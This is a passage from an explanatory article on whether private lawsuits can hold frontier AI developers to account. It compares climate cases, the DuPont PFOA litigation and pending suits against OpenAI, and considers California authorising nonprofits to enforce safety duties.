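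The European Court of Human Rights rejected the four women's individual claims because climate change didn't affect any of them severely enough. But it let the association sue without proving that its members would have qualified individually. The association had to be lawfully established, dedicated to the cause, and able to represent the people affected. The court allowed this partly because today's decisions place burdens on future generations, who have no say in them. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, in part by failing to set a proper national limit on emissions.

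An association could try a similar claim against a European government that left people unprotected from dangerous AI, but it would struggle to provide comparable evidence. The Swiss case rested on measured emissions, broad scientific agreement and heatwaves that had already killed people. Nobody can calculate a limit for frontier models equivalent to a limit on emissions, and experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. The court also stressed that its approach to associations reflected the special features of climate change, so it might not extend that approach to AI.

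Claims on behalf of people not yet born usually need living claimants. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and "generations yet unborn", but few courts have gone that far. Germany's Constitutional Court was more cautious in 2021. It let living young people complain that weak climate targets would force drastic emissions cuts on them after 2030, but it did not give the unborn enforceable rights. Legislators then raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to a 65% cut.

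Even a successful case may not change much. Both chambers of Switzerland's parliament declared in June 2024 that the country didn't need to do more in response to the ruling. In the United States, 21 young people sued the federal government over climate change in 2015. An appeals court accepted that some of them had suffered real injuries but ruled that judges couldn't order the national plan they wanted. The case ended in 2025 without a trial.

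### Are private suits worth having?

The best argument for private enforcement is that it doesn't depend on an official who may be busy, short of money or friendly with the industry. LASST, for example, sued OpenAI seven weeks before Bonta did.

A private suit can also reveal a danger to many people, because it can force a company to hand over documents. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer named Wilbur Tennant sued the chemical company DuPont over his dying cattle. His lawyer obtained more than 110,000 pages, which showed that DuPont had spent decades studying the health effects of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The lawyer sent the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency, and DuPont later paid $16.5 million to settle the agency's claims that it had withheld information.

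Documents could be just as important in AI cases, but even a state can struggle to get them. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A private claimant can ask a judge to compel better answers, but normally only if the case reaches discovery. If the court decides that LASST lacks standing, LASST may never see OpenAI's internal records. A settlement can also keep documents secret.

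Private suits can also come late and take years to resolve. DuPont had been using PFOA for almost 50 years when Tennant sued. The Swiss women first took their complaint to their government in 2016 and waited more than seven years for the European ruling, during which a frontier developer can train several generations of models.

Private enforcement is also patchy because it depends on which victims find lawyers, which groups have donors and which failures become public. Public enforcement is patchy too, though less so. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages in their complaints, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Sharing the work helps states without AI specialists, but many of the claims also resemble earlier ones against Meta. Lawyers may prefer harms they already know how to prove.

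Judges rarely have the expertise to decide how to test or contain a frontier model. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let states and private groups use federal nuisance law to limit power companies' emissions. It said an expert agency was better equipped to set those limits than individual judges issuing separate orders. That reasoning is less persuasive for frontier AI because no US agency has comparable authority over how developers train models.

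Private suits therefore work better for enforcing clear duties than for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A judge can tell whether a company ran the tests it promised or disconnected a test environment from the internet. California's legislature could let approved nonprofits seek court orders enforcing such duties without proving a loss, since the federal injury rule doesn't bind the state's courts. It could limit abuse by offering no damages and requiring a group to notify the attorney general before it sues.
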